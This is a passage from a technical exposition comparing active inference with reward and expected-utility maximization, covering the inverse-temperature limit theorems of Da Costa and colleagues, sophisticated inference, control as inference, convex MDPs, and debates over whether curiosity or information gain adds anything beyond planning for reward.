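where the sum runs over all states s′. The number β is the inverse temperature, a name borrowed from statistical mechanics, and it sets how sharply the preferences concentrate on the most rewarding states.

Why an exponential? Rewards add up over time, whereas the probabilities of independent events multiply, and the exponential function turns sums into products. The preference for a whole trajectory is then the product of the preferences for its states, and taking the logarithm gives back the total reward:

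ln C_β(s₁, …, s_T) = β[R(s₁) + … + R(s_T)] − constant

The rule is easy to apply to the robot's utilities of 0 for nothing, 0.75 for the glass and 1 for the mug:

| Outcome | Reward | Preference at β = 1 | Preference at β = 10 | Limit as β grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.17 | 0.00004 | 0 |
| Glass | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Mug | 1 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 1 |

At any finite β, we can reverse the conversion by taking the logarithm of each preference probability and dividing by β. This recovers the original rewards except for their zero point and, if we don't know β, their unit. A utility function leaves both of these open anyway. *Decision, Inference, and Information* (Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré, 2025) uses the same identity with β set to 1, so that utility is the logarithm of the preference. The preference distribution of the robot in the hallway gave 0.9 to a gripper with the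 mug and 0.1 to an empty one. If the mug is worth 10 more than an empty gripper, the robot's β is about 0.22.

Two kinds of preference distribution are harder to convert back into rewards. If a distribution gives a state zero probability, the logarithm of that probability is minus infinity, so the state has no corresponding finite reward. If a distribution over whole trajectories is not a product of preferences for single states, its logarithm gives a reward that depends on the history, as in the example of the cat.

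In the limit, shown in the last column of the table, the conversion cannot be reversed. Getting the glass and getting nothing both have a preference of zero, so the distribution no longer shows which is better. The proofs avoid this by comparing the agent's options first and letting β grow afterwards. At every finite β, a plan certain to bring the glass scores 0.75β better than one certain to bring nothing, and the difference grows with β.

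### Why reward wins as β grows

Da Costa and colleagues begin with an MDP in which the agent always sees what state it is in. Nothing is ambiguous there, and the expected free energy of an action sequence reduces to the divergence between the states the agent predicts and the states it prefers. If we insert C_β and multiply out, we get

G = −β E[R] − H + constant

where E[R] is the expected total reward and H is the entropy of the predicted trajectory, a measure in nats of how widely the predictions are spread. (The entropy is what remains of information gain when an observation reveals the state completely.) Minimizing G is therefore the same as maximizing βE[R] + H. The entropy does not depend on β, and with finitely many states and time steps it cannot exceed a fixed size. So if one sequence has even slightly more expected reward than another, it will have the lower G once β is large enough.

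Da Costa and colleagues prove in Lemma 14 that, in the limit of infinite β, every action sequence that minimizes expected free energy also maximizes expected reward. The converse does not hold, because the agent breaks ties in favor of higher entropy. Suppose one button delivers the mug to the left-hand table, another delivers it to the left-hand or right-hand table with equal probability, and the robot gets the same reward either way. A reward maximizer is indifferent between the buttons, but an active inference agent presses the random one because its predictions are then spread over two states, which raises H by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Da Costa and colleagues describe this as keeping options open. That description fits when the agent will later choose among the states it has kept within reach, but here the robot gains no options because chance picks the table.

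The same algebra also shows that a large enough β puts all the action sequences in order of expected reward, except for ties, whereas the lemma covers only the best sequence. The β required depends on the problem. Two sequences that differ by 0.1 in expected reward may need a β ten times as large as two that differ by 1. If β is too small, the entropy can outweigh the reward, and the agents may choose differently. The lemma therefore translates one objective into the other for plans fixed in advance, provided that we may raise β whenever the rewards are closer together.

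### Planning more than one step ahead

Agents can usually do better than follow a plan fixed in advance. The standard for reward maximizers is Bellman optimality. A policy here gives an action for every state and time, and it is Bellman optimal if no other policy has a higher expected reward from any state at any time.

Backward induction starts at the last decision, finds the best action in every state the agent might be in, and records how much reward each state is then worth. It then uses those values to find the best actions at the previous decision, and so on back to the start. Da Costa and colleagues show that this method produces a Bellman optimal policy, and that every Bellman optimal policy satisfies the equations of backward induction. So an active inference agent maximizes reward in the full sense only if its choices agree with backward induction.

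The standard active inference scheme instead weights each complete sequence of actions by exp(−G) and adds up the weights of all the sequences that begin with the same action. The agent then takes the first action with the largest total. If only one decision remains, each sequence is a single action and there is nothing to add up, so by Lemma 14 the agent picks an action with the highest expected reward. The standard scheme is therefore Bellman optimal for a horizon of one step in the limit of infinite β (Theorem 15).

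A small example shows what goes wrong when there are two steps. The agent first chooses between Safe and Fork. Safe leads to a reward of 0.6 whatever the agent does next. Fork leads to state u or state v with equal probability, and the agent sees which one it has reached before it acts again. Going left at u or right at v gives a reward of 1, and going the other way gives 0. All rewards arrive at the end.

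Backward induction starts with the second decision. The best action is left at u and right at v, and each is worth 1, so Fork is also worth 1 and is better than Safe. The standard scheme instead compares four fixed sequences. Safe followed by either action has an expected reward of 0.6. Fork followed by left earns the reward only if the agent arrives at u, and Fork followed by right earns it only if the agent arrives at v, so each has an expected reward of 0.5.

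| First action | Value by backward induction | Expected reward of the best fixed sequence | G in the standard scheme | G in the recursive scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6β | −0.6β |
| Fork | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5β − 0.69 | −β − 0.69 |

The values of G omit a constant that is the same in all four cells. The 0.69 is the entropy from not knowing whether Fork will lead to u or v. Each first action begins two sequences with equal scores, so the standard scheme only has to compare −0.6β with −0.5β − 0.69. Safe has the lower G when β is above about 6.9. At β = 20, the standard scheme gives Safe 79% of the total weight and picks it, and Safe's share approaches 100% as β increases.

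If the agent ended up at u, it would plan again and correctly go left. It makes its mistake at the start, when it evaluates Fork as if it had to commit to left or right before seeing where it is. In a deterministic environment where the agent sees every state, committing in advance loses no reward, and the standard scheme should maximize reward over any finite horizon. When Da Costa and colleagues say that the scheme is optimal for one step "but not beyond", they mean that optimality is not guaranteed in general over longer horizons, though the scheme can still achieve it in some cases.

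The recursive scheme, which Friston and others published in 2021 under the name sophisticated inference, removes the mistake. It defines the expected free energy of an action as the divergence at the next step plus the average G of the actions the agent will choose after that, given the state it then finds itself in:

G(aₜ | sₜ) = D[Q(sₜ₊₁ | aₜ, sₜ) ‖ C_β(sₜ₊₁)] + E[G(aₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁)]

The average includes only actions that minimize G at the later state. The agent will go left at u and right at v, so it expects to win 1 either way, and the G of Fork falls to −β − 0.69. In this example, the recursive scheme picks Fork for every positive β.

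Theorem 16 extends this to any finite horizon. In the limit of infinite β, the recursive scheme makes Bellman optimal choices and agrees with backward induction, except that it again breaks ties by entropy. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. With one step left, the result is Theorem 15. Now suppose the agent's choices are optimal from the second step onwards. At the first step, it maximizes β times the expected reward given those later choices, plus an entropy that does not grow with β, so for large β it chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Since its later choices are also optimal, the whole policy is Bellman optimal.

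This is a full objective translation, except for the ties. If we raise the reward for Safe to 0.9 or change the odds of reaching u, we can convert the new problem by the same rule, and for large β both agents rank the actions in the same order.

The translation also maps internal parts onto internal parts if both machines run the two algorithms as written. Suppose an engineer overwrites the worth of state u with 0 in the machine that uses backward induction. The worth of Fork drops to 0.5, and the machine switches to Safe. The corresponding change in the active inference machine is to replace the G stored for u, which is −β, with 0. At high β, that machine switches to Safe too. But a reward maximizer need not use backward induction. Model-free learners store a score for each action in each state and have no model of what their actions lead to, while every active inference agent has such a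 model. If an engineer changes the probability that an active inference agent assigns to reaching u, its next choice may change. A model-free agent has no such probability to change, even if it has always picked the same actions. We can't tell from Theorem 16 which kind of machine we are looking at.

### Hidden states, and what the theorems require

In a POMDP, expected free energy also contains the ambiguity term. Multiplied out as before, it is

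G = −β E[R] − H + ambiguity + constant

Ambiguity, like entropy, does not grow with β. Da Costa and colleagues therefore find, as in Lemma 14, that among fixed action sequences, those that minimize G for very large β also maximize expected reward. When sequences tie on expected reward, minimizing G now favors those whose future states are varied and whose observations reveal those states clearly. Da Costa and colleagues extend the one-step and recursive results to POMDPs without a separate proof. This is reasonable because a POMDP becomes an MDP if we treat the agent's beliefs as its states. Friston and colleagues also describe this as the usual way to solve POMDPs.

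The robot in the hallway faces a version of the choice between Safe and Fork. Its expected reward is 7.5 if it looks and then follows the camera, and 5 if it walks straight in. The standard scheme can't account for following the camera, because a fixed sequence of actions specifies the room in advance. Looking and then entering the kitchen, whatever the camera shows, has an expected reward of only 4. The robot still looked when β was 0.22, because the camera offered 0.27 nats of information and the penalty of 1 for looking amounted to 0.22 nats. Once β rises above 0.27, the penalty outweighs the information, and the robot walks straight in. Sharpening the standard robot's preferences therefore lowers its expected reward from 7.5 to 5, even though it was supposed to make the robot act like a reward maximizer. A recursive robot with sharp preferences looks first and gets an expected reward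 of 7.5.

The theorems hold under the following conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states, actions and observations, and the task ends after a fixed number of steps. Future rewards count as much as immediate ones.
- Rewards are finite, depend only on the current state and add up over time. A reward that also depends on the previous state and action is allowed, because we can make those part of the current state.
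- The agent knows the reward function and all the transition probabilities. In a POMDP it also knows how probable each observation is in each state.
- Its inferences are exact, so that variational free energy reaches its minimum. In an MDP this is automatic.
- Its preference distribution is C_β, and β goes to infinity.
- It evaluates all the available options and takes the one with the best score. If more than one decision remains, it evaluates them recursively.

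The condition that the probabilities are known ensures that the chosen action is the best one in the real environment. Two agents can agree without it if both use the same model, right or wrong, because the algebra depends only on what the agent predicts. For example, a robot that wrongly believes that left wins at v as well as at u will make the same mistake under either description.

Exact inference and complete planning are hard to achieve outside small examples. With 4 actions and 10 steps, there are already more than a million action sequences. Practical programs cut off unpromising branches or treat time steps as independent. Sophisticated inference as published does not generally infer exactly, so how close it comes to the maximum reward depends on its approximations. Da Costa and colleagues still expect it to "vastly outperform" the standard scheme in most reward tasks. The theorems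 show that it can do better, but not how often a task contains a choice like Fork, or how much an approximate version would gain. Reward maximizers face the same computational difficulties. Sweeney and colleagues point out that planning in finite-horizon POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems. Rewriting the objective does not change this.

The theorems also do not cover learning. An active inference agent that does not know the transition probabilities can start with a prior over them and update it, and it can learn which states produce reward by counting how often the two occur together. Da Costa and colleagues describe these methods but prove nothing about whether the agent will end up maximizing reward. They warn that an agent that infers its state wrongly will record its counts under the wrong states.

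### Control as inference

Researchers in reinforcement learning have their own way of treating action as inference. In 1988 Gregory Cooper and Ross Shachter replaced reward with an extra random variable, so that maximizing reward meant making a desired observation as probable as possible. The modern version is called control as inference, and Sergey Levine gave a widely used account of it in 2018. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) compares it with active inference.

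Control as inference adds an optimality variable O to each time step. O is 1 if the agent acted optimally at that step, and its probability depends on the reward r:

P(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

Rewards must be zero or negative for this to be a probability, so we subtract the largest reward from all of them. The agent then assumes that O is 1 at every step and infers which actions it must have taken. Suppose there are two actions with rewards of 0 and −1, both equally likely beforehand. Given that O is 1, their probabilities are in the ratio of 1 to e⁻¹, so the agent takes the better action 73% of the time and the worse one 27%. If we multiply the rewards by 10, which has the same effect as multiplying β by 10, the agent almost never takes the worse action.

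Levine pointed out that an agent conditioning on success will infer that it was lucky if it may revise its beliefs about chance as well as about its own actions. For example, suppose the agent must choose between a certain reward of −2 and a coin toss that gives 0 or −10. The certain option makes O = 1 with probability e⁻², about 0.14, and the coin toss does so with probability 0.5. The agent therefore favours the coin toss, although the toss has an expected reward of −5. The usual remedy is to hold the transition probabilities fixed, so that the agent can explain its success only by its choice of action. It then compares expected rewards of −2 and −5 and takes the certain option about 95% of the time.

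With the transition probabilities fixed, and all actions equally likely beforehand, the agent in an MDP maximizes

E[r] + H(actions)

where H(actions) is the entropy of its choices. This is known as maximum entropy reinforcement learning. It is not quite reward maximization, since the agent gets a bonus for acting unpredictably, but the bonus becomes negligible as we scale the rewards up. Active inference in an MDP has a bonus for varied states instead. If two buttons open the same door, pressing either of them at random earns the bonus in control as inference and earns nothing in active inference.

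Sweeney and colleagues show that policies in maximum entropy reinforcement learning and active inference have the same form. Both multiply the prior probability of an action by the exponential of a score. In maximum entropy reinforcement learning, the score is the expected reward from that action onwards, including entropy bonuses. In active inference, it is −G. The policies are identical if the two scores are equal, but G usually contains information gain, which the other score lacks. Sweeney and colleagues therefore describe the frameworks as strongly related in structure but "not formally identical".

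Millidge and colleagues trace the difference to where each framework puts the agent's goals. A generative model has a prior, for how probable each observation is overall, and a likelihood, for how probable it is in a given state. Active inference puts the goals in the prior over observations. Control as inference puts them in the likelihood of the optimality variable. Bayes' theorem connects the two quantities:

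ln P(o | s) = ln P(o) + ln [P(s | o) / P(s)]

On average, the last term is the information gain, so an agent with its goals in the prior seeks both preferred observations and information. Millidge and colleagues then construct a variant of active inference with its goals in the likelihood, by setting P(o | s) equal to exp(r). The reward now takes up the whole left-hand side of the equation, and information gain no longer appears as a separate motive. The remaining terms are the expected reward, a measure of how far the predicted states depart from the transition probabilities, and a measure of how far the policy departs from the prior over actions. These are exactly the terms of the control-as-inference objective in an MDP.

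The two objectives are the same function, so they rank all policies the same way in any MDP, whatever the scale of the rewards. The result is therefore an objective translation, and it does not need β to go to infinity. However, it translates a modified form of active inference, without its curiosity term, into maximum entropy reinforcement learning. We still have to scale up the rewards to get from there to plain reward maximization.

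Moving the goals into the likelihood also causes a problem when states are hidden. For the mug robot, the likelihood contains the camera's accuracy of 0.85. If the rewards overwrite that figure, the robot can no longer use the camera to work out where the mug is. Control as inference can keep the figure because it has a separate variable for reward. Millidge and colleagues say that the variant has one fewer degree of freedom, so they match it to control as inference in an MDP, although the variant is written for a POMDP. Ordinary active inference also mixes its goals with its model of the world, but it puts them in the prior over observations, which leaves the camera's accuracy unchanged. In a control-as-inference robot, an engineer could change the reward for the mug without affecting what the robot learns from its camera. That change has no counterpart in the variant, which uses one set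 of numbers for both, so the result is not a mechanism translation for agents with hidden states.

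## Where do active inference and utility maximization choose differently?

The theorems showing that an active inference agent acts like a reward maximizer require β to grow without limit. Any actual agent has a finite β, so its choices can depart from reward maximization even if it can observe its whole environment and has only one decision to make.

### A lottery that beats both its prizes

Suppose a robot puts the mug away by pressing one of four buttons. A mug on the desk is worth 1, and a mug on the left or right shelf is worth 0.9. The robot will see where the mug ends up, so there is no ambiguity. Its expected free energy, leaving out a constant that is the same for every button, is

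G = −β E[R] − H

where H is again the entropy of the predicted outcome. These are the values at β = 1:

| Button | Where the mug goes | Expected reward | Entropy | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Desk | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | Left or right shelf, with equal probability | 0.9 | 0.693 | −1.593 |
| 3 | Left shelf | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 4 | Right shelf | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |

The active inference robot presses button 2, which has the lowest G. A reward maximizer presses button 1.

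Choosing different utilities for the three places does not remove the disagreement. The expected utility of button 2 is always the average of the two shelves' utilities, so it can't be higher than both. Yet active inference ranks button 2 above both button 3 and button 4. This violates the Independence axiom, because the robot ranks the shelves equally and so should rank a coin toss between them exactly as high as either one.

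An observer who saw only the robot's choices could still fit a utility function to them, but not a useful one. The robot prefers button 2 to button 1, and if button 2 is broken, it prefers button 1 to buttons 3 and 4. These choices fit only if the desk and both shelves have the same utility, and a function like that fits any behaviour. If the robot instead chooses at random using a softmax with a precision of 1, it presses button 2 about 39% of the time, button 1 about 22%, and buttons 3 and 4 about 20% each. A softmax over expected utilities could never favour button 2 over both 3 and 4.

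If we raise β, button 1 overtakes button 2 at β = 6.93, where 0.1β = 0.693. Above that value both agents press button 1, but they still rank the other buttons differently, because button 2 stays 0.693 ahead of buttons 3 and 4 at every finite β. If someone disconnects button 1, the robot goes back to tossing the coin. It will even give up some reward to do so. If the left shelf is worth 0.91 instead of 0.9, the robot prefers the coin toss to the better shelf until β passes 138.6.

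### Can a cleverer reward function close the gap?

Reward functions in reinforcement learning can depend on the action as well as the state, so we could award 1.593 for pressing button 2 and leave the other rewards unchanged. A reward maximizer would then rank the four buttons exactly as the active inference robot does.

This stops working if the robot can also randomize. Tossing its own coin to choose between buttons 3 and 4 leads to the same predicted outcomes as pressing button 2. If G depends only on the predicted outcomes, this policy also has a G of −1.593, but the patched reward function gives it only 0.9.

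Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf (2026), in *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process*, prove the general result for agents that choose policies under a fixed model. Let q(s, a) be the probability, at a given time step, that the agent is in state s and takes action a. With a fixed reward function r, the expected reward at that step is

Σ q(s, a) r(s, a)

This is linear in q. If the agent tosses a coin to decide which of two policies to follow, its frequencies are the average of the two sets of frequencies, and its expected reward is the average of the two expected rewards. The expected free energy has the form

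G = Σ q(s, a) ℓ(s, a) − H(states)

summed over time steps, where ℓ is the cost of ending up in places or with observations that the agent does not prefer. The cost is linear too, but the entropy is not. Mixing two policies that lead to different states spreads the predictions more widely than either policy does, so the mixture can have a lower G than both. In mathematical terms, G is a convex function of the frequencies, and a task with such an objective is a convex MDP. A fixed reward function must rate a mixture of two equally good policies the same as each of them, so it cannot reproduce this ranking.

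A reward maximizer always has at least one optimal policy that involves no randomizing. In the example, however, the active inference robot at β = 1 does best by randomizing, putting the mug on the desk 36% of the time and on each shelf 32% of the time. This matches its preference distribution and lowers G to −2.03.

Milosevic and colleagues also show that G behaves locally like a reward, provided that the reward may depend on the policy. In our example, the reward for a place is

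r(s) = ln C(s) − ln q(s) − 1

where C(s) is the preference for the place and q(s) is how often the current policy leads there. Suppose the robot uses the desk 98% of the time and each shelf 1%. The reward is then −2.01 for the desk and 2.47 for a shelf, so the robot should use the shelves more, and as it does so their reward falls. At the best policy all three rewards equal −1, and no change of policy brings any gain. We could freeze the rewards at those values, and the best policy would be optimal under a fixed reward function. But so would every other policy, since all three places would pay the same.

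The result depends on which entropy the objective contains. In a fully observed MDP, the recursive scheme scores the spread of the next state separately for each current state and action. It gives the robot no credit for tossing its own coin, although it still favours button 2. Each pair of state and action then has a fixed score, and a reward maximizer that receives this score as its reward will choose as the recursive agent does, at any β. However, the score depends on the odds of the coin. If the coin is replaced with one that lands on the left shelf 99% of the time, the entropy falls to 0.056 nats and the G of button 2 rises to −0.956. The active inference robot now presses button 1, while a reward maximizer with the old reward function still gets 1.593 for button 2 and presses that. So a reward function written in advance gives a behavioural translation for one environment, and an objective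 translation requires recalculating the rewards whenever the odds change.

Rewards for states and actions have limits unrelated to active inference, and David Abel and colleagues studied such limits in 2021. Suppose we want a robot to keep to the same side in two corridors, either left or right. If a reward function makes "always left" and "always right" both optimal from every starting point, then left and right must be equally good in each corridor. Going left in one corridor and right in the other is therefore also optimal, which is what we wanted to rule out. The usual remedy is to include the side the robot last used in the state, so that it can be rewarded for staying on that side.

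### The terms that separate the two objectives

*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk et al., 2026) gives an exact list of the terms by which active inference differs from reward maximization. It starts with the variational free energy of a model that contains the agent's preferences as exponentiated rewards. Minimizing this free energy alone is ordinary probabilistic inference, and adding different entropy terms gives different planning objectives. In the table below, θ stands for anything about the world that the agent is still learning, such as the accuracy of a camera, and "H(x given y)" is the average uncertainty that remains about x when y is known.

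| Objective, to be minimized | Entropies added at each future step |
|---|---|
| Plain inference | None |
| Reward maximization | + H(action given previous state) |
| Risk-minimizing planning | + H(action given previous state) − H(state given previous state and action) |
| Active inference | + H(action given previous state) − H(state given previous state and action) + 2 H(observation given state and θ) − H(observation given state) |

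All three planning objectives include the action entropy, which corrects plain inference's bonus for unpredictable actions and the reliance on luck that Levine pointed out. Nuijten and colleagues take this correction from Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2024). With it, the agent minimizes the cross-entropy between the states it predicts and the states it prefers, which amounts to maximizing expected reward.

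In the lottery example, the entropy of the next state is 0.693 nats for button 2, the coin toss, and zero for the other buttons. Subtracting this entropy from the score produces the whole gap between button 2 and buttons 3 and 4.

The two observation entropies can be regrouped into an ambiguity and an expected information gain. One of the two copies of H(observation given state and θ) is the ambiguity, which counts against a plan. The other copy, minus H(observation given state), is the negative of the information the agent expects to gain about θ. Nuijten and colleagues call this expected gain novelty, and it counts in favour of a plan. A robot that already knows how accurate its camera is has nothing to learn about θ, so only the ambiguity remains.

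Nuijten and colleagues also tested the objectives in three grid worlds, where the full active inference objective did better than versions that lacked either the action correction or the observation terms. Because these tests compared only versions of one planner, they don't show how the full version would compare with a reward maximizer that takes account of everything it may learn later. Most of the debate about curiosity is about that second comparison.

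### Does a utility maximizer look for information?

Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility*, simulated a mouse in a T-shaped maze. The cheese is in the left or the right arm, with equal probability, and a cue in the lower arm shows which. The mouse starts in the centre and has two moves. Once it enters the left or right arm it cannot leave. Finding the cheese is worth 6, the wrong arm is worth −6, and everything else is worth 0. (An arm yields the expected result 98% of the time.)

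Sajid and colleagues ran three agents for 50 trials each. The agent that minimized expected free energy went to the cue and then to the cheese in every trial. The agent that maximized only information gain went to the cue, but its objective gave it no reason to go on to the cheese. The expected utility maximizer was as likely to stay in the centre on its first move as to visit the cue. They conclude that maximizing expected utility produces "purely exploitive behavior", because such an agent gives no weight to information.

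In *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, Kuhn (2025) replies that an expected utility maximizer would also go to the cue. He assigns the cheese a utility of 1 and the wrong arm a utility of −1. Guessing an arm then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0, while going to the cue and then to the cheese has a utility of 1. An agent that compares these two lotteries will visit the cue, even though it places no value on information for its own sake.

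Kuhn is right, and the simulated result has the same cause as the standard scheme's mistake over Safe and Fork. All ten plans that the agents could consider were fixed sequences, such as "cue, then left" or "stay, then right", and each had an expected utility of 0. They could not consider the plan "cue, then whichever arm the cue indicates", which has an expected utility of 0.98 × 6 − 0.02 × 6 = 5.76 in the simulation. The utility maximizer did use the cue when it happened to go there, but it could not foresee this when choosing a plan.

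In the maze, information gain hides this mistake because it sends the agent to the cue anyway. All ten sequences tie on preferences, so any small bonus for information is enough to decide between them, and the cue provides 0.69 nats about the location of the cheese, compared with 0.60 for entering an arm. Because of the same tie, a small reward elsewhere can outweigh the information gain. Suppose crumbs in the centre are worth 1 for each move spent there. By the same formula, the active inference agent now stays in the centre for both moves and collects 2. A utility maximizer that can plan to enter whichever arm the cue indicates goes to the cue and expects 5.76.

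*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024) uses a second version of the maze, in which the agent can leave an arm after entering it. The correct arm pays $1,000 for each step spent there, and the wrong arm costs $1,000 for each step. Over two steps, visiting the cue first earns a certain $1,000. Trying an arm first earns $2,000 if it is the correct one and nothing if it is not, since the agent then switches arms and wins back its loss. Both plans therefore average $1,000. The paper describes a reward maximizer that picks its first move at random from all four locations, because each has an expected immediate reward of zero. But this agent looks only one step ahead. An agent that plans both steps never stays in the middle and then guesses, because that plan has an expected total of zero.

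A reward maximizer that plans ahead is indifferent between the cue and the arms here, but Kuhn points out that this holds only if utility is proportional to money. If utility is the square root of the amount in thousands of dollars, trying an arm has an expected utility of 0.5 × √2 = 0.71, and the cue has an expected utility of 1. Economists have used such curves to represent caution since the eighteenth century, so explaining a preference for the safe and informative option doesn't require a separate curiosity term.

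A more recent test has a similar problem. In *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) built the Reactivity Maze, in which the goal is in one of two places and a cue shows which. After visiting the cue, the agent resumes from a random place, so it has to adapt its later moves. It can also take a safe exit worth 0.33. When a control knob is at its highest setting, an agent that uses the cue can reach the goal for certain and earn 1, whereas one that guesses is equally likely to gain or lose 1. Planners without an information term did not seek the cue, and planners whose later actions could not depend on later states could not use it. Planners with both features solved the maze.

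A reward maximizer that keeps track of what it will and won't know would go to the cue, since 1 is more than 0.33, so this result does not show that reward alone is insufficient. The reward-only planner used an approximation that lets later actions depend on where the goal is, even if the agent has not visited the cue. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) describes the same weakness in an older approximation called QMDP, in which the agent never gathers information because it is assumed to see the full state at the next step.

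### Is expected utility a special case of active inference?

Kuhn uses "subsumption thesis" for the claim that active inference contains expected utility theory as a special case. He thinks it matters a lot because much of welfare economics adds up the well-being of individuals who are assumed to maximize expected utility.

There are two arguments for treating expected utility maximization as a special case of active inference. Sajid and colleagues set the information gain in G to zero, which leaves expected utility. The algebra is correct, but the same method would make any term a special case of the sum it belongs to. Expected utility maximization would be a special case in a stronger sense if some choice of preferences and world model made an active inference agent maximize expected utility without changing the formula. The second argument uses large values of β, which can achieve this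 within the limits of the theorems.

Da Costa and colleagues claim that any reinforcement learning agent that satisfies their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some implicit preferences and predictions. This claim is about translating behaviour, and the preferences can be any that fit that behaviour. One assumption is that the agent responds deterministically to its environment when the environment is described in enough detail. Wei considers it an open question whether real environments meet the technical form of this condition.

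In Kuhn's counterexample, a paraglider must choose between two mountains separated by a chasm. The first climb succeeds with probability 0.6 and leads to a height of 1 km. The second succeeds with probability 0.4 and leads to 1.5 km. A failed climb ends in the chasm, at a height of 0. If reward equals height, both climbs have an expected reward of 0.6 and an entropy of 0.67 nats. Active inference therefore gives them the same G, about −1.27 at β = 1, and the agent is indifferent. A risk-averse expected utility maximizer, whose utility is the square root of height, expects 0.6 from the first climb and 0.49 from the second, so it picks the first. A risk-seeking one, whose utility is the square of height, expects 0.6 and 0.9, so it picks the second.

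The example shows that converting rewards into preferences can lose something when the agent's utilities are not proportional to the rewards. This is a much weaker result than the one from the lottery with the four buttons. If we build the preference distribution from the square roots of the heights, the active inference agent also becomes cautious and climbs the first mountain, whereas no utilities for the three places would have helped in the lottery. Kuhn recognises that changing the preference distribution solves the mountain example, but doubts that supporters of active inference can accept this, because they want to derive behaviour from physics and not from personal tastes. That is an objection to their philosophy, since the mathematics allows two agents to have different preference distributions.

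He then builds a bridge between the theories through bounded rationality, the study of agents for whom deliberation is costly. Start with a utility maximizer and a default distribution P over outcomes. The agent can move the outcomes away from the default, but each nat of divergence costs 1/β. It therefore maximizes

E[U] − (1/β) D[Q ‖ P]

where Q is the distribution of outcomes that it brings about. The best Q, if the agent could choose freely, is proportional to P exp(βU). If we take this ideal as a preference distribution, maximizing the formula is the same as minimizing the divergence between Q and the preferences, which is the expected free energy in an MDP.

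In the four-button example, suppose that by default the mug is equally likely to end up in any of the three places. The penalty for making sure that it goes to one particular place is then ln 3, or 1.10 nats, while the penalty for narrowing it down to the two shelves is only 0.41. At β = 1, button 1 is worth 1 − 1.10 = −0.10 and button 2 is worth 0.9 − 0.41 = 0.49. The preference for the coin toss now looks like a result of the larger penalty on more precise outcomes.

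The equivalence requires the same default for every action. Kuhn starts with a separate default for each action and then assumes that the resulting preferences do not depend on the action. Without that assumption, the equivalence fails. For example, if the default for each button is what the button does, pressing it incurs no penalty, button 2 is worth 0.9, and the bounded agent presses button 1.

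The objectives differ when there are hidden states, even if we grant the assumption. Kuhn finds that the bounded agent minimizes G without the ambiguity term. Both agents have the same information-gain term, but they treat noisy observations differently. Suppose a robot can work in a lit room or in a dark one where its sensor readings are random, and it has no preference among the readings. An active inference robot picks the lit room, while a bounded utility maximizer is indifferent.

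### What is information worth?

In decision theory, the value of an observation is how much more utility an agent can expect with it than without it. For the robot in the hallway, looking is worth 3.5. If the mug were worth 1,000 instead of 10, looking would be worth 350, but the information gain would still be 0.27 nats.

Wei asks how well the second quantity substitutes for the first. He compares three planners that all update their beliefs after each observation. A naive planner maximizes reward but plans as though it will never observe anything again. A Bayes-optimal planner maximizes reward and accounts for what it will learn. An active inference agent using the standard scheme plans like the naive one, but adds information gain to the reward.

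He shows that the advantage of planning for the next observation is never negative and is at most

R_max / (1 − γ) × √(2 × information gain)

where R_max is the largest possible reward and γ is the discount factor, which makes a reward one step later count γ times as much. An observation that carries no information is therefore worth nothing. The converse doesn't follow, because a very informative observation can also be worth nothing.

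Wei's main theorem limits how far each planner can fall short of the Bayes-optimal one:

- **Naive planner:** at most A + K γ R_max / (1 − γ)
- **Active inference:** at most A + K γ R_max / (1 − γ) − K

A measures how much the naive planner's values disagree with the optimal policy, and K is proportional to the information the optimal planner gathers. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards no larger than 1, the part of the limit that depends on information falls from 9K to 8K. This supports the view that curiosity makes up for some of what a fixed plan leaves out.

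The improvement is modest and concerns a worst-case limit, so the active inference agent need not do better in any particular task. The theorem also assumes that preferences are strong enough to keep the agent from being distracted, that by one measure the active inference policy is at least as close to the optimal policy as the naive policy is, and that every step yields at least 2 nats of information. An observation can provide 2 nats only if it distinguishes between at least eight possibilities. An observation with two possible results provides at most 0.69 nats, so the theorem covers neither the T-maze nor the robot in the hallway. Wei calls his assumptions conservative and says that in many practical tasks the uncertainty disappears within a few steps, which makes the differences between the planners small.

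The recursive scheme changes the role of curiosity. It already plans for what it will learn, so the reward part of its objective is exactly that of the Bayes-optimal planner. Information gain then comes on top. Up to a constant factor, the agent maximizes

reward + (1/β) × information gain

and it may gather more information than it can use.

For example, suppose someone has tossed a coin and covered it, and nothing depends on how it landed. The robot can give up 0.3 units of reward to see it. A reward maximizer won't look. An agent that follows the formula gains ln 2 = 0.693 nats from looking, so it looks if 0.693/β is more than 0.3, which means β must be below 2.31. At β = 1, it looks after every new toss. After 100 tosses, it has given up 30 units of reward to learn results that don't affect anything else it does.

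Wei also proves that the active inference reward is a concave function of the agent's belief. As a result, an unsure agent can receive more reward than a certain one, because it has more left to learn. In a pure reward problem, more certainty never lowers the value an optimal agent can expect.

An economist could match this behaviour by assigning utility to knowledge. Wei shows how to write the active inference objective as a reward on beliefs, and robotics researchers already use such rewards for tasks like exploring an area. The utility function must then rank the agent's states of knowledge as well as states of the world.

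### Not all versions of expected free energy are curious about the coin

Some papers define expected free energy as the risk over states plus ambiguity. Risk over states is the divergence between the states that the agent predicts and the states it prefers. Looking at the coin does not change how it landed, so the predicted states of the coin are the same either way. There is no ambiguity either, because a covered coin always looks covered and an uncovered coin always shows its face. The agent therefore gets nothing in return for the 0.3. These are the scores under the two definitions, relative to not looking:

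| | Information gain plus preferred observations | Risk over states plus ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Do not look | 0 | 0 |
| Look | 0.3β − 0.693 | 0.3β |

The agent scored by risk over states does not look, whatever positive value β takes. It can still seek useful information. If it plans recursively, it will visit the cue in the first T-maze, because it can expect to get the cheese after seeing the cue.

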